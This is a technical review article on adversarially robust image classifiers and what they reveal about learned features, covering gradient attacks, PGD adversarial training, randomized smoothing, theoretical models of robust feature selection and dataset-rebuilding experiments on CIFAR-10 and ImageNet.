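# Using adversarially robust models to study what neural networks learn

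## What robust models are and why they serve as instruments

An adversarially robust model is a neural network whose output stays the same when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Researchers first built such models as a defence. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change no person can see, and anyone able to compute that change can attack the classifier. From about 2018, some of the same researchers also used robust models to study what networks learn. An ordinary network and a robust one trained on the same images rely on different patterns in them, so comparing the two helps show what each has learned. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) reviewed this second line of work in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*. They argued that adversarial examples, the inputs altered in this way, expose properties of a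 network that its accuracy does not, because they act directly on its decisions.

### The panda and the gibbon

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. The change doesn't have to be invisible to people. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, in the units the network uses. They then gave the result to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent. The change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out,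 and people who look at a magnified version of the change find no meaningful structure in it.

The recipe for the change uses the network's own gradient. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the loss grow. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the sign of each entry, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

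x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to the image.

Tiny changes do so much damage because their effects add up. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.007 this way shifts the sum by about a thousand times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for this arithmetic to apply, and the success of such a crude attack supports their argument.

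### Training against the worst case

The obvious remedy is to train on such images. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss equally between clean images and images freshly perturbed against the current network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Two control networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 per cent of these examples. So the benefit comes from choosing the perturbation against the network.

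Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the remedy into an optimisation problem, which most later work has adopted:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause by making an allowed change δ to one image. The outer minimum is over the model's weights, which the trainer chooses to keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε, and under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε. When ε = 0, the attacker cannot change the image and the formula reduces to ordinary training, so a standard model lies at one end of the scale set by ε.

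No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient-sign steps instead of the older method's single large step. For one training image under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
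2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at the image as it now stands.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the budget: any pixel now more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the final image, with its original label.

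For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with value 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient steps keep raising it, it goes to 105, 107, and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations.

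Adversarial training with PGD could go wrong in two ways. First, PGD might stop at a poor local maximum, so that training defends against a weak attack. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that uses only gradients, though they acknowledged that isolated, worse perturbations could exist. Second, the weight update might be wrong, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies using the gradient at the worst perturbation, but its smoothness assumptions fail for common network components. The justification is instead empirical, since the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

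The resulting CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3 per cent of clean test images, 56.1 per cent under a one-step attack, and 45.8 per cent under a twenty-step PGD attack. These figures are from 2017, but they still illustrate that a "robust" model resists far more attacks than a standard one and still fails often, and that testing with a weak attack overstates its robustness. Using a weak attack in training is a bigger problem. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on one-step examples with a large ε fitted the peculiarities of those examples and had no resistance to PGD.

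### Randomized smoothing

A test by attack can only report that the attack failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out that stronger attackers had later broken many published defences, and they developed the main alternative, which comes with a proof. Take any classifier f. To classify an image x, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ many times over, run f on each noisy copy, and return the most frequent answer. If f gives the top class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the vote cannot change for any perturbation of ℓ2 size below

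R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about f. It asks which classifier, among all those with these two probabilities, a given shift would hurt most; with two classes the answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and R is the distance at which even that one still holds. In practice one estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability.

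On ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images at radius 0.5, with 67 per cent accuracy on clean images. At radius 3.0, they certified 12 per cent, with 44 per cent accuracy on clean images. Their robust classifier is inconvenient to look inside because its output is a vote over many noisy runs. Adversarial training yields a single network that processes an image once, with one set of activations to examine.

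### Features, robust and non-robust

Neither method says what a network relies on. For that one needs a definition of "feature" that does not depend on whether people have a word for it, and the usual one comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them a feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers. How furry an animal looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixels that nobody could describe. They take a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to mean zero and variance one so that the numbers are comparable. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

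E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

which is to say that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the agreement survives the worst allowed change to each input:

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those within the budget ε. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can perturb an image so that the feature indicates the wrong label.

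A weighted sum of pixels can be useful without being robust. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst change lowers y·f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the panda example. Suppose two features each have usefulness 0.5, and ε is 0.03. If the absolute weights of the first add up to 10, it keeps 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 under attack and is robust. If those of the second add up to 100, it drops to 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 and is not robust. An ordinary training loss doesn't distinguish between them, because both predict the label equally well on unperturbed data, but the adversarial loss penalises the second.

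Whether a feature is robust in this sense depends on the set Δ, so using a different norm or a larger ε changes which features count as robust. The definition also admits features that the intuition behind it would exclude. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one might count as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. They answer that their experiments rule out such mixtures, although their formulas do not.

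### Representation, underspecification and distillation

A network's representation of an input is the vector of activations it computes for that input at a given layer, by default the layer just before the classifier. That layer is a natural choice because the classifier uses only weighted sums of its activations. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat each activation there as one feature in the sense just defined, and the whole vector as the set of features the network has learned. If g(x) is this vector for an input x, we can compare g across networks, attach a new classifier to it for a new task, or search for a different image with nearly the same g(x). That search produces very different images for robust and standard models.

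In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data, because their held-out scores don't distinguish the good ones from the bad. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit equally well. In their experiments on images, medical records and language, changing only the random seed left the test score about the same but changed the results of stress tests, which are evaluations that probe one particular behaviour.

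D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, in which the highest-scoring predictor has to use the wrong pattern. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Copies trained the same way should share that fault, whatever the random seed. It is not obvious whether non-robust features are a structural problem. D'Amour and colleagues cite the work on them under structural conflict, which is right if such features raise test accuracy, because standard training will then always favour them. But where several mixtures of features score equally well, standard training picks among them arbitrarily, and a robustness constraint is one way to narrow the choice.

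Knowledge distillation means training one network, the student, to match another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed the version that most later work starts from. A classifier produces a score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities, with a temperature T that is normally 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For scores of 10, 5 and 0, T = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At T = 5 they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the order among the wrong answers is plain to see. That order is what the method is after. A picture of a BMW has very little chance of passing for a garbage truck, Hinton and colleagues remark, and far less of passing for a carrot. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) the same idea appears geometrically: high probabilities for several classes may mean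 that the image lies near the boundary between them. The student minimises a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, the usual measure of mismatch between probabilities:

loss = a · CE(true labels, student at T = 1) + b · T² · CE(teacher at T, student at T)

The factor T² compensates for gradients that shrink as the temperature rises. The best results generally came when a was considerably smaller than b. The term also covers students that match a teacher's representations or gradients.

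Hinton and colleagues trained a large network, the teacher, that made 67 test errors on MNIST. A smaller network, the student, made 146 errors when trained normally, but 74 when its training targets included the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. A teacher's outputs evidently carry a good deal of information about how it generalises, so researchers can use a student to test what a robust teacher has learned that a standard one has not.

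### Two models alike except for ε

Most of this research compares two networks trained with the same architecture, data and optimiser, one with ε = 0 and one with ε above zero. Researchers attribute any systematic difference in what the networks learned to the robustness constraint. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made this comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), and concluded that robust and standard networks learn fundamentally different representations. The robust networks also had input gradients that people could interpret. Training at several values of ε strengthens the inference, because an effect of the constraint should grow or shrink with ε.

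It is hard to train two networks that differ only in ε. D'Amour and colleagues' results on random seeds show that two standard networks can also differ, so separating the effect of the constraint from chance takes several runs at each ε. A network trained with random noise of the same size is a useful additional control, as it was for Goodfellow and colleagues. The networks must also be large enough to learn from both clean and adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into giving every image the same label, though the same networks learned well from clean images.

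Robust models are usually less accurate than standard ones on clean inputs. In Mądry and colleagues' study, the wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2 per cent with normal training and 87.3 per cent with adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that standard accuracy fell as ε rose whenever they trained on a full dataset, even when they mixed clean images into each batch. With few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, especially on MNIST. The usual loss of accuracy makes it harder to attribute differences between two networks' representations to adversarial training, because those differences may partly reflect that one network does the task less well. One could choose a weaker standard network with matching accuracy, but then the pair would differ in something besides ε. The loss also matters for underspecification, because a robust model that scores eight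 points lower is not one of the equally good solutions that ordinary training might have returned.

The experimenter also chooses the budget, which the data do not determine. For ℓ∞ training, Tsipras and colleagues used 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST, 4/255 on CIFAR-10 (half of what Mądry and colleagues used) and 0.005 on the reduced ImageNet, and they say the right set of perturbations depends on the domain. Because people choose perturbations that a human viewer would ignore, some of the resemblance between robust models and human vision is built in, as Tsipras and colleagues note. Ilyas and colleagues similarly describe robust training as imposing a prior, a preference set in advance, on the features a classifier may learn. How far the resemblance goes beyond what the experimenter put in has to be tested. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the representations only as "seemingly closer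 to our human intuitions" and say this property still awaits confirmation.

The hardest limit to get around is that the robust model is a different model from the standard one. If a standard network calls a picture a dog and its robust counterpart responds to the ears and muzzle, we learn that the ears and muzzle contain enough information to support the label. The standard network may be using that information, a faint pattern across the fur that robust training would have suppressed, or both. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If they are right, an explanation of the robust model that people can understand leaves out the part of the standard network that they find hardest to interpret, and only an experiment on the standard network can show how large that part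 is.

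## Mathematical models in which robust training selects different features

Nobody can list all the features a network might use on photographs, so it is hard to check which ones it uses. On an artificial dataset, the researcher chooses the features and can sometimes prove which of them ordinary and adversarial training will select. Several groups have done this since 2018, and in most of their datasets the two kinds of training select different features. The groups disagree on why ordinary training selects fragile features, and on whether robust training replaces a network's features or only cleans them.

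### One strong feature and many weak ones

The simplest of these datasets comes from Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} drawn independently from N(ηy, 1)

Each weak feature is drawn from N(ηy, 1), the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where y is the label. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. The sign of the average therefore gives the right label 99.87 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the strong feature.

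An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by the full 0.06 against the label, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then predicts the label correctly only 0.13 per cent of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and its accuracy stays at 95 per cent.

A cleverer way of combining the features does not help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

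δp/(1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ attacker whose budget ε is at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on clean inputs therefore keeps at most 19 per cent under attack, and one that is 96 per cent accurate keeps at most 76 per cent. The bound covers every classifier, linear or not, however much data it learns from.

The proof uses the 5 per cent of clean inputs whose strong feature points to the wrong label while the weak features, taken together, point to the right one. A classifier with a total error of 1 per cent can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so its answer matches the weak features on at least four-fifths of them. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like one of these conflicting clean inputs from the opposite class. The classifier therefore still follows the weak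 features at least four-fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. These attacked inputs contribute at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent, to its accuracy under attack. Inputs whose strong feature was already wrong look entirely like the other class after the attack, and counting them does not raise the bound.

The condition on ε matters because the average of the weak features remains the better choice against a budget of 0.01. Its mean is still two standard deviations from zero, and it is right 97.7 per cent of the time.

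Tsipras and colleagues also worked out which features a linear classifier learns when it is trained with a standard margin loss and the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d). Ordinary training gives more than 99 per cent accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1 per cent under attack. Adversarial training puts no weight on the weak features and gives accuracy p on both clean and attacked inputs. A weight w on a weak feature adds ηw to the classifier's average margin, and the attacker can subtract εw, so under attack the feature lowers the average margin once ε exceeds η. In effect, the attacker's budget ε sets the minimum correlation with the label that a feature needs to be useful. They saw the same cutoff in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, while adversarial training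 gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into this dataset. If p were 1, a classifier could be perfectly accurate using the strong feature alone. Because p is below 1 and no other feature is robust, the most accurate classifier has to be fragile, which makes the fault structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Photographs may not involve this conflict, since people seem to recognise them both accurately and robustly. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks also use brittle features that people ignore.

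### Two Gaussian clouds

In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, features can be more or less robust. An input with label y comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ* and covariance Σ*, so the two classes form clouds of the same shape on opposite sides of the origin. The learner estimates a mean μ and a covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, and predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the data vary little, while an ℓ2 attacker can move an input equally far in every direction. A non-robust feature in this model is a direction in which a change that is small in ℓ2 distance is large under the classifier's weighting. For a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the variance is the same in every direction.

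Robust training fits the same distributions to inputs under the worst ℓ2 perturbation. For small budgets, Ilyas and colleagues proved that the learned mean is still μ*, while the learned covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ* + (1/λ)·I + √((1/λ)·Σ* + ¼Σ*²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows roughly as √ε. At ε = 0 the formula gives back Σ*. As ε grows, the learned cloud becomes rounder.

Suppose there are two independent features. The first has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and gives 84.1 per cent accuracy on its own. The second has class means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It gives 97.7 per cent on its own but is fragile, because a change of only 0.4 moves it from one class mean to the other. Ordinary training weights the features 1 to 20 and reaches 98.7 per cent. Under robust training, with 1/λ set to 0.1 for illustration, the learned variances rise from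 1 and 0.01 to about 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 1.46. The classifier still uses the second feature but relies on it far less, and accuracy on clean inputs drops to 90.8 per cent. The weights are the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input, and the angle between this gradient and the line joining the class means falls from about 76 degrees to about 49.

This is the model's explanation for why people can interpret robust networks' gradients, but it is weaker than the example suggests. Ilyas and colleagues proved only that the largest angle between the gradient and the line between the class means, over all possible positions of those means, is smaller for the robust classifier. If the means lie along one of the clouds' axes, the standard and robust classifiers' gradients both point along the line between them, so robust training doesn't change the gradient's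 direction. The formula for Σᵣ also solves a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows. And since Gaussian clouds fill the whole space, the model cannot represent off-manifold robustness, meaning resistance to changes that lead away from realistic images.

### Feature purification

Linear models leave out something important, because a deep network learns its features as well as the weights on them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analysed a network with one hidden layer, on data for which a solution both accurate and robust exists. Each input is

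x = Mz + ξ

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are orthogonal patterns, zⱼ is the amount of pattern Mⱼ in the input, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are non-zero, with k well below √d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, where zⱼ has weight w*ⱼ.

After ordinary training, many of the hidden neurons have weights that look like this, up to constant factors:

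wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ w*ⱼ′ Mⱼ′, summed over every j′ other than j

The neuron has learned one pure pattern, plus a trace of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. The mixture has almost no effect when the input is clean, because a clean input contains only a few of the patterns. A perturbation that includes a little of every pattern excites the mixture about √d times as strongly as a clean input of the same length, which is a factor of 100 when d = 10,000.

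The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the patterns, weighted as they are in the label, always correlates slightly with the label. Later steps don't remove the mixture because it barely hurts performance on clean data. Allen-Zhu and Li add that ordinary training would introduce the mixture even into a network that started with pure patterns.

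They proved that ordinary training on this data gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and nearly zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited examples. Subsequent adversarial training makes the network robust to almost every ℓ2 perturbation of size just under 1/√k, while changing its weights by a vanishing fraction of their size. With d = 10,000 and k = 25, and ignoring constants, that radius is about 0.2, compared with at most about 0.01 for any linear classifier. On their account, adversarial training mostly purifies a small part of each feature the network already has, without learning new robust features or discarding non-robust ones. In experiments on CIFAR-10, they took ResNet-34 networks with over 80 per cent clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and trained them adversarially until they reached over 65 per cent clean accuracy and over 42 per cent robust accuracy. The hidden weights stayed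 strongly correlated with their values before adversarial training.

That last result depends partly on the study's design. Allen-Zhu and Li start adversarial training from a network that has already had ordinary training. They do this instead of the usual comparison of two separately trained networks because such networks can compute similar things with quite different neurons, and no one knows how to match up the neurons in general. Their theory predicts that the mixtures never form in a network trained adversarially from the start. For the proof, they also fix the output weights and raise the neurons' thresholds by hand during training.

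Ordinary training could have produced an accurate and robust network in this model but didn't, so the fragility is not structural. It is not quite the usual kind of underspecification either, because the direction of the mixture depends on the data and hardly at all on the random starting weights. Retraining with new seeds would therefore give the same weakness every time. This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

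Allen-Zhu and Li state that the result needs both gradient descent and sparse data. They note that on well-behaved Gaussian mixtures with linear labels, ordinary gradient descent already achieves the best possible robustness.

### Replacing features instead of cleaning them

A different dataset leads to nearly the opposite account. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, divide each input into patches. A few patches contain a strong pattern for the class, like a cat's ears, and many contain a weak one, like a faint texture. Their small convolutional network could also classify perfectly using either kind of pattern.

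In the simulation, each input has one patch containing a strong pattern of strength 2 and fifteen containing a weak pattern of strength 1. Early in training, the growth of each feature depends on the sum of the cubes of its strengths, which is 8 for the strong pattern and 15 for the weak one. In standard training, the network therefore learns the weak pattern first, and the loss falls close to zero and learning nearly stops before it has learned much of the strong one. Adversarial training, with a budget of 1.2, starts the same way, because the network's weights are still so small that a gradient-based attack hardly alters the input. Once the network has learned the weak pattern, the attack can cancel that pattern completely, because the budget exceeds its strength, but can only reduce the strong pattern from 2 to 0.8. The network then stops learning the weak pattern and continues learning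 the strong one, and robust accuracy begins to rise from zero at around epoch 150.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, adversarial training trims features that ordinary training had already found, whereas in Li and Li's model it learns features that ordinary training had barely learned. Both proofs can be correct because they assume different data. After ordinary training, each neuron's largest component is already a robust pattern in Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse data, but not in Li and Li's patch data. Which account fits a real network depends on how much of the robust features the same network learns under standard training, which has to be measured. Li and Li's proof covers two-layer networks and a one-step attack, and they leave deep networks and PGD to later work.

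Networks can learn robust features without adversarial training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study classes made up of several clusters. Gradient descent tends to make each neuron learn an average of the cluster centres, which is easy to attack. If the labels identify the cluster instead of just the class, a two-layer network can reach optimal robustness.

In one model, robustness does not require a different representation. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2024) considers a numerical target that depends on the input only through a few hidden directions, and assumes that the target and those directions are statistically independent of all the others. Averaging any predictor's output over the irrelevant directions then cannot increase its worst-case squared error under an ℓ2 attack. The best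 robust predictor therefore needs only the directions that ordinary training is already meant to find, and it is enough to train the first layer normally and the output layer robustly. Training every layer robustly can do worse. If real networks were like this, differences between robust and standard representations would result from how people train them rather than from what robustness requires.

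*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the theory to simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. Adversarial pretraining makes them optimally robust on new tasks, while standard pretraining does not, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Adversarial pretraining can still reduce clean accuracy when data is unlimited, as in Tsipras and colleagues' model. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses patch data to analyse why a very robust teacher can fail to make its student robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* hypothesizes, but does not prove, that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features partly because these interfere with other features stored in the same dimensions.

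### From constructed data to trained networks

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem concerns a single constructed dataset, which is enough to refute the general claim that more data will always make an accurate classifier robust. But the theorem does not show that CIFAR-10 resembles that dataset. The eight points of clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' network lost are consistent with such a resemblance, but equally consistent with the network being too small or having too few training images.

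The theorems about training are more useful for studying real networks, because they describe a mechanism with observable effects. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right, the perturbations that fool a standard network should be spread over many patterns, while those that fool a robust one should be concentrated on a few and look more like parts of real images. They found this in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that something like purification happens there, but not that purification is the full explanation, since Li and Li's account would also lead us to expect attacks on a robust network to involve strong, visible patterns.

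In all of these models, fragility also comes from patterns in the data or the labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes such cases from "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that do not directly use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these bugs exist and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. In principle, then, a network could become more robust by losing its bugs, without changing the features it uses on ordinary images.

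## Experiments that rebuild the training data from a model's features

Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate robust from non-robust features in real photographs. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images so that only some of the original features still predicted the labels, trained new networks on the rebuilt images, and tested those networks on ordinary photographs. A new network that does well on the ordinary photographs must have learned something useful from the features that still predicted the labels.

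### Images rebuilt to match a robust network

The first construction aims to keep only the features that a robust network uses.

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image, say of a ship, and record the robust network's representation of it.
3. Draw another training image at random, whatever its label. Suppose it shows a frog.
4. Change the frog's pixels by gradient descent, in 1,000 small steps, until the robust network's representation of it is as close as possible to that of the ship.
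5. Store the result with the label "ship", and repeat for every image in the training set.

The random starting image is meant to make all other features useless for predicting the label. A feature that the robust network does not use should keep the value it had in the frog image, and frog images are no more likely than images of any other class to end up with the label "ship". This assumes that step 4 changes only the intended features, which nobody can guarantee.

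Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they used the same steps to build a second dataset from a standard network. The table gives the percentage of normal CIFAR-10 test images that each network labelled correctly without an attack and under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
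| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing the images alone raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5 to 48.2 per cent. In the control, images rebuilt from the standard network gave good accuracy but almost no robustness, so the rebuilding process did not cause the gain. Those images still looked much like the random pictures they started from. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the old one, so the images cannot simply encode the old network's weights.

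The new network is still far less robust than the one that supplied its features, partly because its robustness does not fully generalise beyond its training images. Under the weaker attack, a network trained on rebuilt images was right on 77.3 per cent of its own training images, 62.5 per cent of rebuilt test images and 48.3 per cent of normal test images. Later tests with other attacks found less robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. They measured an accuracy of about 19 per cent at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.9 per cent, and about 12 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0 per cent in a replication at the larger budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training.

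According to the replication, the gap comes from non-robust features that survive in the rebuilt images. If so, step 4 filters out these features less completely than assumed, and the usual name for the images, "robust dataset", overstates how robust they are. The experiment still supports a more limited conclusion. In their 2019 reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues use it as a counterexample to any claim that a standard component of training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet architecture, produces fragile networks regardless of the data.

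### Images relabelled after an attack

The second construction is meant to isolate the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network, chose a wrong class for each training image, and used PGD to perturb the image until the network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the perturbed image with the wrong class. The ℓ2 budget was again 0.5. If spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this changes each value by about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. To a person, the new dataset looks like the old one with the wrong labels.

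They chose the wrong classes in two ways. In the random version, each image gets a class drawn at random, so what a person sees in the picture barely predicts its label. In the deterministic version, each image gets the class after its own in the list, so all the cats are labeled "deer" and all the deer are labeled "dog". What a person sees then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learns this rule will classify every cat in the test set as a deer.

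New networks trained on these images were tested on normal photographs with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy, the random version gave 63.3 per cent and the deterministic version 43.7 per cent. On the reduced ImageNet, which has nine classes, they gave 87.9 and 64.4 per cent. Training on the original images gives over 95 per cent on both datasets.

These numbers are evidence that networks learn from non-robust features. A small perturbation can turn a cat's non-robust features into a deer's but, by definition, cannot do this to its robust ones. If a network trained on perturbed cats labelled "deer" then recognises real deer, it must have learned what deer look like from the perturbations, and images of real deer must contain the same patterns.

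The deterministic result also cannot come from features that mix a useful robust part with a useless fragile part, which the formal definition allows. An attack on such a feature would flip only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate "cat", so the new network would learn to associate that part with "deer" and would fail on normal photographs.

### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

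In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on this work, with replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed to a weakness in the random version. A perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly towards the new label. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages zero before the attack, both among images labelled "cat" and among those labelled "dog". Afterwards it averages 0.1 and −0.1 respectively. The signal is faint, but the feature is still higher for "cat" than for "dog", as it is in ordinary images, so a network could learn from it.

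To measure the leak, Goh took the ten features of a provably robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images using only those features. With random labels, it reached 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set. This is a lower bound, because robust features that are not linear could leak as well. Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, which appears to be the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 per cent. A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows a leak of similar size. They made the random-label dataset with a robust network, whose perturbations contain few non-robust features, and the new network reached 25.2 per cent.

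Goh found no leak in the deterministic version, where the same test gave 6.81 per cent, below chance. If all dogs are relabelled "cat", the feature moves only from −1 to −0.9 among images with that label, so its sign is still wrong for a cat. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that the concern was valid and was one of their main reasons for making the deterministic version. The 43.7 per cent result, though lower, is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 per cent.

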